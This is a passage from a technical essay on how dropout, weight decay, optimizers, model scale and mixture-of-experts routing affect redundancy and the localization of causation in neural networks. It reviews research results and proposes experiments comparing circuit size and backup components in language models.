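For example, let w = 4. One neuron with u = v = 2 has a penalty of 8. Four copies that keep u = 2 and cut v to 0.5 have a total penalty of 17, even though the penalty on their outgoing weights is lower. Four copies with u = v = 1 have a total penalty of 8, the same as the single neuron.

*In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2014) proves the general version. In a network like this, penalizing all the squared weights is equivalent to limiting each neuron's incoming weight vector to length 1 and penalizing the sum of the absolute outgoing weights. The paper also points out that some optimal solution uses at most one more neuron than there are training examples, though training may find a different one. *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* (Savarese, Evron and colleagues, 2019)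 fitted ten data points with 20 neurons and with 100 neurons. Both networks reached the lowest possible cost, so the penalty did not favor the smaller one.

The tie depends on each contribution being a product of two weights. If it is a product of L weights, the least cost of k separate copies is

L · |w|^(2/L) · k^(1 − 2/L)

which grows with k whenever L is more than 2. *Geometry of Optimization and Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) uses the same kind of product, taken along every path from input to output, as a measure of a network's size. Longer products are common in frontier models. In DeepSeek's experts, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, each with its own incoming weights, and the outgoing weights make three factors. With L = 3, ten copies cost about 2.15 times as much as one. Copying a mechanism that runs through several layers would cost even more.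 A squared-weight penalty might therefore favor localized causation slightly in these models, although their activation functions don't scale exactly as a ReLU does, and the normalization between layers weakens the link between weight size and output.

Frontier developers, however, use AdamW and Muon, which shrink the weights directly, separately from the gradient step. For these optimizers, that isn't equivalent to adding a squared-weight penalty to the loss. *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (Xie and Li, 2024) proves that if AdamW uses all the data at every step and converges, it ends at a point that satisfies the optimality conditions for minimizing the loss with no weight larger than 1/λ in absolute value, where λ is the decay coefficient. At the usual λ of 0.1, the limit is 10. Most weights in a language model are far smaller than that, so the limit would seldom favor splitting a weight between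 copies.

*Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (Chen, Li and Liu, 2025) finds a similar limit for Muon, on the largest singular value of each weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Copies make no difference to this limit either. If k identical neurons have incoming vectors of length a and outgoing vectors of length b, the largest singular values of the two matrices are a√k and b√k. Their product, kab, is the size of the neurons' combined contribution, so the limit on that contribution does not depend on k.

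These results describe where training would end up if it continued long enough. Real runs stop earlier, and their learning rate falls throughout most of training. Apte notes that transformers' feed-forward matrices can have singular values above 1/λ, so Muon's limit may sometimes matter. The gentler decay Apte proposes would remove that limit in the long run. None of this gives a strong reason to expect more copies or fewer.

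### Spare copies take up room

A copy also uses neurons that could have done something else. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity that a network gives to feature i as

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where wᵢ is the vector that represents the feature. Capacity is 1 if the feature's direction is perpendicular to all the others, and lower if they interfere. In the pentagon from the first section, where five features share two dimensions, each has a capacity of 2/5. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions, so features compete for a fixed budget.

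In the best allocation, a little more capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount whichever feature received it. The exceptions are very important features, which already have the maximum capacity of 1, and unimportant ones, which get none. Scherlis and colleagues solved for the exact allocation in a small network with quadratic activations. The table shows their solution for five features that are each active about one time in eleven.

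| Importance of feature | 2 neurons | 3 neurons | 4 neurons | 5 neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.3 | 1 |

Each of the first five neurons improves the representation of some feature. A sixth would have nothing new to represent, so it could copy an existing feature without loss. With fewer than six neurons, a copy of the most important feature would displace part of another feature.

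This can be combined with the dropout calculation. Suppose each copy displaces something worth c to the loss. The total cost of k copies is then p/(1 − p) · y²/k + ck, which is lowest at

k = y · √(p / ((1 − p)c))

With p = 0.1, y = 1 and c = 0.001, the best number is about ten. If space is more valuable, with c = 0.01, it is about three. Without dropout, the variance term disappears and the best number is one. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, suggest that this competition may explain why dropout reduced the number of features in their small networks.

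The argument is about spare copies and has little bearing on how many neurons each feature involves. For example, two neurons can represent one feature by rising together and another by one rising while the other falls. Each feature is then spread over both neurons, but neither feature has a spare copy, because the two features take up both dimensions. So a network short of capacity may have almost no redundancy and still look diffuse to someone who ablates single neurons.

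### New skills come before redundancy

Whether large models are short of capacity depends on how much there is to learn. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suggest that a model's knowledge consists of separate units that it either has or lacks, such as a fact or an algorithm. They call these *quanta*, but the idea has nothing to do with storing numbers in fewer bits. It requires three assumptions:

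1. Prediction breaks down into a list of discrete skills.
2. A well-trained model learns the most useful skills first.
3. The k-th skill is useful on a fraction of examples proportional to k^−(α+1).

If each skill needs C parameters, a model with N parameters can learn about N/C skills. The total loss from the skills it hasn't learned is proportional to N^−α, the kind of power law researchers observe as models grow. For the Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues measured an α of about 0.083. At that value, doubling the parameters removes about 6% of the loss that a larger model could remove, and halving that loss takes about 4,200 times as many skills. The list of useful skills is very long, so a larger model has plenty of uses for its extra capacity other than copying skills it already has.

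Michaud and colleagues tested whether networks can behave like this by building a dataset with 500 subtasks. Each subtask was to say whether the sum of three particular bits out of 100 was odd or even, and some subtasks came up much more often than others. Larger networks solved more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency. The loss on a single subtask fell suddenly at some network size, while the average loss over all subtasks fell smoothly.

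On most tokens of real text, the Pythia models' loss improved at several model sizes instead of one. Michaud and colleagues take this as a sign that several skills contribute to the same prediction. If so, a larger model's output could have more causes without the model storing anything twice, because newly learned skills add to what the old ones already do. Causation would become more diffuse among features. This differs from growing redundancy and needs different evidence.

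Data also limits how many skills a model can learn. If each skill requires a minimum number of examples, the number of skills learnable from D tokens grows as D^(1/(1+α)), or about D^0.92. Spare capacity appears when parameters grow faster than this. From DeepSeek-V3 to V4-Pro, total parameters grew 2.4-fold and training tokens grew 2.2-fold, which would increase the number of learnable skills about 2.1-fold. By this crude estimate, total parameters and learnable skills grew by almost the same factor. Active parameters grew only 1.3-fold, so if they are the right measure of capacity, the newer model would have less spare capacity.

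The theory assumes that a model stores each skill once, so it can't be evidence that models do. It does show that if an extra copy of a skill takes as much capacity as a new skill, learning the new skill is usually the better use of that capacity.

Superposition makes the effect of width harder to predict, because a model doesn't need a separate dimension for each feature. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained small networks to compress a long list of features into m dimensions and reconstruct them, using weight decay to control the amount of superposition. With strong decay, each network represented about as many features as it had dimensions, so wider networks represented more features. When they reversed the decay to push every feature's vector towards length 1, networks of every width represented nearly all the features. Extra width then reduced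 the interference between features, with both the squared overlap between two features' vectors and the loss falling as 1/m.

Liu and colleagues found similar behaviour in four families of open language models, treating each token in the vocabulary as a feature. The part of the loss that depends on size fell as m^−0.91. The average squared overlap between token vectors also fell roughly as 1/m, but this is weak evidence about what training does, since random vectors have the same average.

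The exponent doesn't settle the question about copies either, because an older theory also predicts a loss proportional to 1/width. In that theory, many parts of a network do the same task with independent errors, and averaging k noisy estimates divides the variance by k. Liu and colleagues reply that this applies mainly to networks with more parameters than their data requires, whereas language models have far more to represent than they have dimensions. Their reply is plausible, but it repeats the capacity argument without separately testing it.

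All four open models in the last section have a hidden dimension of 7,168. At that width, a typical overlap is about 0.012, and the space has room for at most about 26 million directions that are equally close to perpendicular. Adding experts at a constant width doesn't change these numbers. The added neurons can compute new features, but the features have to share the same stream.

Liu and colleagues expect weight decay to suppress superposition in large models too, so the weaker decay that Apte proposes might increase it. More superposition alone would not increase the number of features that contribute to each output.

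### Very wide networks

As a network gets very wide, each neuron's share of a feature can become tiny without the feature becoming more complicated. Suppose n neurons all respond to the same direction in their input, and each supplies 1/n of the result. Ablating one neuron removes 1% of the result when n is 100, and 0.01% when n is 10,000. A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.85 needs 85 neurons in the smaller network and 8,500 in the larger. Ablating the direction removes the whole result in both networks, so width alone has made causation more diffuse among neurons but not among features.

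Training can produce such a network because the neurons start with random weights and no special roles. If there are many more neurons than directions worth detecting, several will start near each useful direction, and the gradient will push them the same way.

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, show how weight decay can complete the process. They trained a network of 200 ReLU neurons on four data points from a function with two bends. The data loss reached its minimum at epoch 447, while the neurons still pointed in many directions. Weight decay then shrank the neurons' contributions until around epoch 16,000. After that, the neurons gathered into tight groups, and by epoch 80,000 the network had come close to the original function. Neurons in the same group compute the same thing up to a scale factor, so the network behaves like a much narrower one,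 even though it still has a hundred or so neurons where a few would do.

Frontier models see most of their text once, rather than making 80,000 passes over four data points, so they never have a long period after fitting their data in which their weights could become more orderly. Xu and colleagues also saw the rows of the query and key matrices line up in a small transformer, but they used a weight decay coefficient of 0.8, eight times the value in the open recipes.

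The bigger problem with applying the 1/n argument to frontier models is that it holds the number of features fixed. If a network divides n neurons equally among F features, each neuron supplies F/n of its feature. With 100 features, increasing the number of neurons from 1,000 to 10,000 reduces that share from 10% to 1%. If the number of features also grows to 1,000, the share stays at 10%. Infinite-width arguments usually increase n while keeping the task the same, whereas in Michaud's model F grows in proportion to n. Which assumption fits frontier models depends on whether the data still contains enough new things to learn.

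### Predictions

The same tools give rough predictions for other trends, such as rounding weights to fewer bits. Rounding resembles dropout in that it adds errors, and independent errors in k copies partly cancel. If rounding changed each copy's contribution by a random 10%, the variance would be 0.01y²/k, about an eleventh of what dropout at 0.1 produces. In practice the variance should be smaller still, because the errors in a neuron's thousands of rounded weights also partly cancel. A model trained with 4-bit weights can also adjust to its particular rounding errors, which it can't do with random dropout.

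Sparse routing can lead a model to store copies of a feature for reasons unrelated to noise. If two experts receive tokens that require the same feature, each may need its own version. The whole model then holds more copies, but only the selected experts run, so a single output can still have few causes.

| Trend | Prediction | Main assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training without dropout | More localized, with fewer copies and backups | Copies have a cost, and training removes those that don't pay for themselves |
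| Gentler weight decay, or Muon | Little change in copies, perhaps more superposition | Results for small networks and fully converged training carry over |
| More parameters and enough new data | No more copies per feature, but possibly more features behind each output | Useful skills don't run out |
| More parameters and the same data | More diffuse among neurons, but not among features | The number of learnable features stays fixed |
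| A single pass over fresh text | Fewer spare copies | New text keeps offering skills worth the space |
| More experts | More copies in the model, but few active on any token | The router sends similar tokens to the same experts |
| Distillation into a smaller model | More localized | The student has too little room for its teacher's spare copies |
| 4-bit training | Little change | Rounding errors mostly cancel, or the model learns to correct them |

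The prediction about dropout has the clearest mathematical support, but the mathematics covers only half of the claim. Dropout encourages a network to make copies, and removing dropout removes that pressure. It doesn't add pressure to eliminate copies that arise by accident, for example because two neurons started out alike. In a network with plenty of room and a neutral penalty on its weights, such copies could survive indefinitely. The prediction that models trained without dropout will be localized therefore also relies on the capacity argument.

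A shortage of fresh text would weaken two pressures against storing duplicate copies of a skill. If developers kept adding parameters, their models would have fewer new skills to fill the extra capacity, so copies would displace less. If developers also brought back dropout to make repeated data more useful, training would reward copies just when models had more room for them.

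## Experiments that train networks with and without dropout

If the theory is right, a network trained with dropout should hold more copies and backups than the same network trained without it. Researchers have compared the two, mostly using small networks that classify images or compute simple functions. Many results support the prediction, but several seem to contradict it, partly because the studies measured different things.

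### Language models trained both ways

Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, trained two kinds of language model from scratch. The BERT-base models, which learn to fill in masked words, trained on 10 billion tokens of web text with a dropout rate of 0 or 0.1. The Pythia models, which predict the next token, had 160 million or 1.4 billion parameters and a dropout rate of 0 or 0.3. Other Pythia models used *early dropout*, which applies dropout only during the first 35% of training.

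The models trained without dropout had a lower loss on held-out text. Without dropout, the Pythia models were also better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and the BERT models answered questions more accurately after fine-tuning. The gain was marginal on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Early dropout was also worse than none. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, a rate of 0.15 did less harm than 0.3.

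These results support developers' decision to stop using dropout, but they don't show how the models work inside. To investigate that, Liu, Bauer and Manning tried to change facts in the BERT models. They took a dataset that phrases each fact in several ways and shuffled the answers within each type of fact, so that the capital of France might become Rome. They then trained two editors to make the models give the new answers, and tested the editors on phrasings they had not trained on.

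The first editor, MEND, changes the model's weights:

1. It computes the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning would use to make the new answer more likely. For each token, a layer's gradient depends on two vectors: the layer's input, u, and the gradient at its output, δ.
2. A small auxiliary network takes u and δ and returns adjusted versions, which determine how to change the layer's weights.
3. Training adjusts the auxiliary network to minimize c · L_edit + L_loc. L_edit is the negative log-probability of the new answer, and L_loc measures how much the model's answers about unrelated facts have shifted. The constant c sets the balance between them.

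The second editor, ReFT, leaves the weights alone and changes the model's activations as it runs. It replaces an activation vector h with

E(h) = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

R picks out four perpendicular directions, so Rh gives the current values along them. Wh + b gives the new values, which the editor has learned to compute. The formula replaces the old values with the new ones and leaves every other direction unchanged. Liu, Bauer and Manning applied it at four layers, to the first and last tokens of the text.

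MEND succeeded more often in the models without dropout after enough training. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.0001), but the paper describes these models as only "slightly more editable" and plots the success rates without stating their values. For ReFT there was no significant difference.

### Why editing is only indirect evidence

Liu, Bauer and Manning hypothesize that dropout leads a model to store "multiple independent copies" of a fact, which makes the fact harder to edit. They didn't count copies or ablate any components, and they avoided causal methods for locating facts because they consider the results too dependent on the input.

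Copies alone wouldn't necessarily make a fact harder for MEND to change. Suppose ten components each add 0.5 to the score for the old answer. The gradient reaches all ten, and each has to change only a tenth as much as a single component adding 5 would. The fact is harder to change if some copies are backups that contribute little before the edit, because they receive little gradient and can restore the old answer afterward.

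Alternatively, different phrasings might rely on different copies. An edit learned from "The capital of France is" might then fail on "France's seat of government is in". The paper's appendix describes something close to this, in which dropout encourages separate pathways for separate wordings. Each answer could still have only a few causes, in which case removing dropout would let a model use the same mechanism for more phrasings without making the cause of any single output more localized.

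The models without dropout were also better in general, which could have made them easier to edit. Comparing models at equal loss would help separate the two explanations. Success at editing also does not reliably indicate where a fact is stored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* by Hase and colleagues, which Liu, Bauer and Manning cite, found that the layers where causal tests locate a fact are often not the best ones to edit.

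The lack of a difference with ReFT is weak evidence against copies, because ReFT overwrites part of the model's state regardless of how many weights produced it. It might work equally well whether a fact is stored once or ten times. The MEND result is similarly weak evidence for copies.

### Small networks become more redundant

In a small network, researchers can remove every neuron in turn and calculate how much information each one carries. Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, did both with networks that classify handwritten digits, using layers of only five neurons. They defined two measures of how the neurons X₁, …, Xₙ carry information about the correct digit Y:

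redundancy = Σᵢ I(Xᵢ; Y) / I(X; Y)

vulnerability = Σᵢ I(Xᵢ; Y | the other neurons) / I(X; Y)

I(X; Y) is the information that the whole layer carries about the digit. Redundancy is roughly the number of neurons that could each supply a typical piece of that information alone. Vulnerability is the number of neurons whose individual loss would destroy that piece. If three neurons all hold the same answer, redundancy is 3 and vulnerability is 0. If working out the answer takes all three, redundancy is 0 and vulnerability is 3.

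Gutknecht and colleagues then trained networks while turning off one randomly chosen neuron in a layer at each step. Vulnerability in that layer fell about 100-fold, while accuracy stayed essentially the same. Removing one neuron after training lowered accuracy by less than 0.3% on average, compared with 2.8–16.9% in networks trained without dropout.

Redundancy, however, rose only moderately. Vulnerability can be low without high redundancy because a network can protect information without copying it. If an answer can be worked out from any two of three neurons but not from any one alone, both redundancy and vulnerability are 0. Error-correcting codes work in a similar way. Dropout might therefore make a network robust to single ablations even if no two of its neurons do the same thing.

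How well dropout protects a network against losing neurons also depends on the task. Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, trained networks with two layers of ten neurons at dropout rates from 0 to 0.5. Some had to copy one of two input bits, and others had to combine the bits by computing XOR, which is 1 when they differ. In both cases, dropout increased the information that pairs of neurons shared. With dropout, the copying networks could lose more than half their neurons without failing. The XOR networks still depended on particular neurons, and failed quickly after losing those that mattered most in combination with others.

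Protecting some information can leave less room for the rest. Bereska and colleagues trained networks on three tasks, each of which was to decide whether the sum of four bits was odd or even. They used a sparse autoencoder to find each network's features and calculated the effective number as

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is feature i's share of the total activation. Ten equally active features give F = 10, while two features with shares of 90% and 10% give about 1.4. As the dropout rate rose from 0 to 0.9, F fell by up to 50%. The fall was sharpest in narrow networks, as one would expect if copies were displacing other features. But accuracy fell as well, so some of the missing features may be ones that the networks simply failed to learn. Bereska and colleagues call the finding preliminary, and they inferred the copies instead of observing them.

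Two studies of image classifiers found signs of redundancy by other methods. *RED* (2021) shrinks networks by merging redundant neurons. It removed more of a network on average if the last layer had been trained with dropout, although the amount varied a lot between runs. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) ranked the filters (the convolutional equivalent of neurons) by importance in a network trained on images of faces. Training with a dropout rate of 0.5 made the network more robust to losing its most important filters, but removing the top 30 still destroyed its performance.

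### Results that seem to contradict this

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, found that dropout had almost no effect in ResNet50, a much larger image classifier. They kept a random subset of the 2,048 neurons in its second-to-last layer, trained a new linear classifier on it, and looked for the smallest subset that gave at least 90% of the full layer's accuracy. In an ordinary ResNet50, they could discard 90% of the neurons for a simple task with ten classes, but only 20% for one of the harder tasks. They then trained versions with dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.8, and the share of neurons they could discard hardly depended on the rate.

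The width of the layer mattered much more. When Nanda and colleagues trained a ResNet50 with only eight neurons in that layer, they needed about 90% of those neurons to get close to full accuracy. They suggest this redundancy may be inevitable in a wide enough layer.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, argue that dropout should have a limited effect, because a network gains nothing from making more copies of its information than it needs to survive the dropout rate it trained with. To test this, they trained digit classifiers at dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, then ablated more and more neurons in random order. The networks were similarly robust at all three rates. But the experiment included no networks trained without dropout, so it can't show what happens when a developer removes dropout.

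They also trained networks on randomly assigned labels, which a network can only memorize. These networks withstood ablation up to about the dropout rate used in training, but their accuracy fell soon after that. The argument about a minimum number of copies therefore describes the memorizing networks well. The networks with correct labels withstood ablation far beyond their dropout rate, so most of their robustness must have had another source, such as having more neurons than the task required.

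Dropout can also increase the number of neurons that each represent one thing, which sounds like the opposite of spreading information out. Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, trained networks to sort patterns into ten classes. They counted a neuron as a *local code* if its activations for one class didn't overlap with its activations for any other. The average number of local codes per network changed as follows:

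| Dropout rate | 0% | 20% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local codes | 18.4 | 16.1 | 20.7 | 34.5 | 73.8 |

The large increases in local codes occur only at dropout rates far above those used for language models, and at 20% dropout the number fell slightly. With only ten classes, 73.8 local codes is an average of more than seven neurons per class. Gale and colleagues suggest that the networks duplicated their local codes to compensate for the noise.

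Dropout can make a network's connections more clustered. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) divided networks into groups of neurons with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. Dropout made these groups more distinct in simple fully connected networks, but the results were more mixed in convolutional networks. An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), reported that in digit classifiers divided into four groups, dropout reduced the average share of a group's connection weight that led outside it from 50% to 46%.

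### How these findings fit together

If a network's neurons cluster into distinct groups, each group may have its own job, which would be evidence of localization. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) expected dropout to reduce clustering by spreading functions over many neurons. They trained 249 digit classifiers and grouped neurons that behaved alike. Dropout made the groups much more distinct but hardly changed their number. Lange and colleagues concluded that the neurons within each group had become near-copies of one another.

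A layer of four neurons can show why the measures seem to disagree. Suppose that without dropout each neuron detects a different feature, A, B, C or D. With dropout, two neurons detect A, the other two detect B, and the network ignores C and D. Then:

- The number of features falls from four to two, as in the parity networks.
- Removing any one neuron no longer removes a feature, as in the digit classifiers with five-neuron layers.
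- The neurons form two groups of identical members, so they are easier to cluster.
- Every neuron still represents exactly one feature, and twice as many represent A.

An output that depends on A now has two neurons as causes instead of one. The clustering and local-code results are therefore compatible with more diffuse causation, even though both sound like localization.

The ResNet50 result needs a different explanation. Nanda and colleagues trained a new classifier for each subset of neurons, so they measured what information the neurons contained. An ablation leaves the rest of the network unchanged and measures what information the network uses. Gutknecht and colleagues point out that the two can differ, because later layers may not be set up to use the information that remains after an ablation. Dropout trains the later layers to work when neurons are missing, and a test that replaces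 those layers can't detect this.

Wide layers may also already be so redundant that dropout adds little. Gutknecht and colleagues found a similar effect of width in a network that compresses and reconstructs pictures of faces. Among versions with 12 to 20 neurons in the narrowest layer, the wider ones were less vulnerable. With 128 neurons in that layer, vulnerability was about zero in every layer.

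| | What they measured | Effect of dropout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gutknecht and colleagues | Accuracy lost after removing one neuron | Much smaller loss |
| Proca and colleagues | Information shared by pairs of neurons | Increase |
| Bereska and colleagues | Effective number of features | Decrease of up to 50% |
| Lange and colleagues | How distinct groups of similar neurons are | Large increase |
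| Filan and colleagues | How distinct groups of connected neurons are | Increase in simple networks, mixed in convolutional ones |
| Gale and colleagues | Neurons that represent a single class | Little change at 20%, large increase at 70% and above |
| Morcos and colleagues | Accuracy as more and more neurons are removed | Similar at rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 |
| Nanda and colleagues | Neurons that a newly trained classifier can do without | Almost none |

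### What removing dropout should change in a language model

Together, the studies make it likely that dropout reduces a network's dependence on individual neurons, often by duplicating what they do. A language model trained without dropout should therefore lose more performance when an experimenter ablates a single important component. That would make single ablations more informative to an auditor.

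Removing dropout from language models probably makes much less difference than it did in the most dramatic experiments. Language models that used dropout typically had a rate of 0.1, while several of the small networks had rates of 0.5 or more. The small networks also dropped whole neurons, whereas GPT-2's form of dropout favors duplicate attention heads more than duplicate feed-forward neurons, so removing it should affect circuits of heads more.

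The effect of dropout also depends on a network's spare capacity. The memorizing networks of Morcos and colleagues, which had little, withstood the removal of units only up to about the fraction that dropout had removed in training. If language models also have little spare capacity, dropout may account for much of the redundancy in those trained with it. Liu, Bauer and Manning found that dropout raised the loss, as would happen if redundant copies displaced useful skills. But dropout also makes training noisier, which could raise the loss even without copies.

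Removing dropout won't eliminate redundancy, since models trained without it also show self-repair. It may not make individual neurons easier to interpret either, because a network with fewer redundant copies can use the freed capacity to represent more features, and those features may share neurons.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies compared circuit size or self-repair in language models trained with and without dropout. To do that, researchers would need pairs of models with the same architecture, starting weights and training data, differing only in dropout. They should compare the models at equal loss as well as after equal training, because dropout slows learning. They would measure circuit size on the same task, using the same kind of component and attribution method.

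Gong and colleagues provide a way to measure the backups. Their method, conditional co-ablation, gives each component u a score:

growth = (effect of ablating u after removing the main components) − (effect of ablating u in the intact model)

The method should give backups high scores. In GPT-2, it distinguished the eight known backup heads from other heads with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.67 for the best method that examined only the intact model. The experimenter has to choose the main components separately in each model, since different heads may do the same job in different models.

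If dropout spreads computation out, the models trained with it should have larger circuits. If dropout mainly creates silent backups, the circuits should be about the same size but the growth scores should be higher. If neither measure changes, something other than dropout must explain GPT-2's backup heads.

Researchers could start with the models that Liu, Bauer and Manning have released. The models with early dropout would be especially useful because most of their training came after dropout stopped. Finding extra backups in them would show that a network can keep backups long after training stops favoring them. The released models can't show which kind of dropout matters, because Liu, Bauer and Manning applied it to the attention and feed-forward blocks together. Testing the prediction that dropping links between tokens creates backup heads would require another pair of models, one with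 dropout only on those links and one without dropout.

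## Experiments with sparse routing and sparse weights

Developers can also build sparsity into the network, by running only a few experts on each token or by forcing most weights to be zero. The leading open models all use experts, while weight sparsity is still a research method. Both seem likely to localize causation, but adding experts does so less reliably than one might expect.

### How a router chooses experts

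A router computes a score for each of a layer's n experts and converts the scores into probabilities pᵢ that add up to 1. The layer runs only the k experts with the highest probabilities:

y = Σ pᵢEᵢ(x) + Σ Sⱼ(x)

The first sum covers the k chosen experts and the second covers the shared experts. The shared experts hold what is needed for all tokens, so that the routed experts don't each have to learn it.

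Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2. Their probabilities are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, so the layer runs the first two and skips the others. Some models then rescale the chosen probabilities to add up to 1, giving 0.73 and 0.27.

Without further pressure, a router may send nearly everything to a few experts and leave the rest untrained. Developers often prevent this with a *load-balancing loss*:

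L = n Σ fᵢPᵢ

Here fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that expert i receives, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router assigns to that expert. With four experts and k = 1, the loss is 1 when both are uniform and 4 when one expert receives every token with probability 1.

*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) and *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) both point out that this loss can push related tokens onto different experts. Training software often computes the loss over a *micro-batch*, which contains only a few documents. If a micro-batch consists of a chemistry paper and a court ruling, the loss is lowest when the two documents together use all the experts equally. The router then has to scatter the chemistry tokens, even if a handful of experts could have specialized in chemistry. Computing the loss over many more documents mostly removes this conflict, because the chemistry experts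 can be idle during the court rulings. Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, balances its experts over the whole batch, according to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*.

### Few active experts don't imply few causes

Only a few experts run on each token by design, but most behaviours involve many tokens, so whether a behaviour's causes sit in a few experts has to be tested. If the router picked 8 of 127 experts at random for each token, a 50-token answer would use about 96% of the experts in every layer. Even a single token's prediction can depend on many more experts than the ones that run on that token, because attention brings in information that other experts computed on earlier tokens.

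The clearest evidence for localization comes from very small networks. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson extended the toy models of superposition to MoEs in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025). They trained a dense network to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them, then divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense network represented more features than it had dimensions, while the MoEs stayed closer to one feature per dimension. Superposition fell as the number of experts rose. Features in different experts can't interfere with each other, so each feature competes with fewer others.

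Chaudhari and colleagues also compared dense and MoE networks of equal active size, using only two or three features. Each expert was as large as the entire dense network, and one expert ran at a time. Some experts behaved much like the dense network, and the rest had less superposition. But the MoEs had two or three times as many parameters in total, so they also had more capacity to represent features.

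At equal total size, the dense network reconstructed its inputs better than the MoEs did at every level of feature sparsity, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. The MoEs therefore had less superposition partly because they stored fewer features. Their routers also received the features already separated, which a language model's router doesn't. Less superposition doesn't by itself mean that each output depends on fewer features.

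### Cleaner neurons in released models

*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) looked for a similar effect in 12 released models. It trained simple classifiers to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and LaTeX commands, from 1 to 64 neurons. In MoEs, the best single neuron often did nearly as well as a larger group, while in dense models it did much worse than the group. Neurons in the dense model OLMo-7B were less specific than those in OLMoE-1B-7B, even though OLMo-7B has seven times as many active parameters. Sparser routing also seemed to make neurons more specific. Neurons in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6% of its experts, were more specific than those in Mixtral, which runs a quarter.

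The method gives MoEs two advantages. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the tokens were already partly sorted. They also kept the best result from all the experts in a layer, whereas a dense layer had only one feed-forward network to test. More importantly, a neuron that detects a concept doesn't necessarily cause the model to act on it.

One test of causation used a language model to label experts in OLMoE, then used prompts on which a given expert should promote a particular word. The expert was usually among the eight in its layer that contributed most to that word. This is weak evidence because OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer, so any expert that runs and promotes the word is among the top eight. On prompts written for other experts, the expert was idle in 80% of cases, but an expert picked at random would be idle on 87.5%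 of tokens, since eight of 64 run. The labels help predict when an expert will run, but these results don't show that the expert is the main cause of the output.

### Editing single experts

In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) intervened directly on experts in language models with about 80 million parameters and 1,024 experts per layer. Each expert is *rank-one*, meaning that it measures its input along one direction and writes its output along another. They compared the output direction with the vocabulary to see which words an expert promotes. One expert, for example, promotes "before", "after" and "prior".

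They intervened in three ways:

- **Blocking an expert.** Without one geographic expert, the probability of geographic words fell by 23% on relevant prompts. Blocking an expert for time words had a similar effect (34%).
- **Rewriting an expert.** Replacing the output direction of a geographic expert reduced the probability of geographic words by 46% and had no effect on unrelated prompts.
- **Steering the router.** Pushing tokens towards a time expert raised the probability of time words by a median of 321% across 44 prompts.

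So a single expert can have a large and specific effect on an output. But blocking the experts that Ternovtsii and Bilak chose for numbers and for connectives such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the router seldom selected them for the test prompts. Blocking random experts had no effect either, but only about a dozen of the 1,024 run at a time, so a random one was probably idle. Steering is also less precise than the other interventions because it changes the routing scores of every expert in the layer.

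Only about 15% of the experts were clear specialists, and another 65% were moderately mixed. Even the specialists are weak evidence about the experts in a frontier model, because a rank-one expert is essentially one neuron with its own gate, while an expert in DeepSeek-V4-Pro has thousands of neurons that can all have different roles.

### Training experts to work in groups

If each behaviour depended on a few experts, one could discard the rest and keep the behaviour. Wang and colleagues tested this with two MoEs that have 1 billion active parameters and 14 billion in total. Each layer has 128 experts, one of them shared, and both models trained on 1 trillion tokens of the same data. They differ in one part of the training objective. The standard MoE chooses experts separately for each token, while the other model, EMO, makes all the tokens in a document choose from the same pool:

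1. The router's probabilities are averaged over all the tokens in the document.
2. The d experts with the highest averages form the document's pool.
3. Each token chooses its k experts from that pool.

The value of d varies randomly between documents, so EMO learns to work with pools of different sizes. It receives no labels for subjects such as medicine or law, so its only signal is that tokens in the same document usually have the same subject.

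Wang and colleagues tested the trained models by keeping only the experts that the router favored on a few examples from a domain, then measuring accuracy in that domain.

| | Standard MoE | EMO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nine multiple-choice tests, full model | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five text-generation tests, full model | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge), full model | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version), full model | 19.3 | 18.5 |
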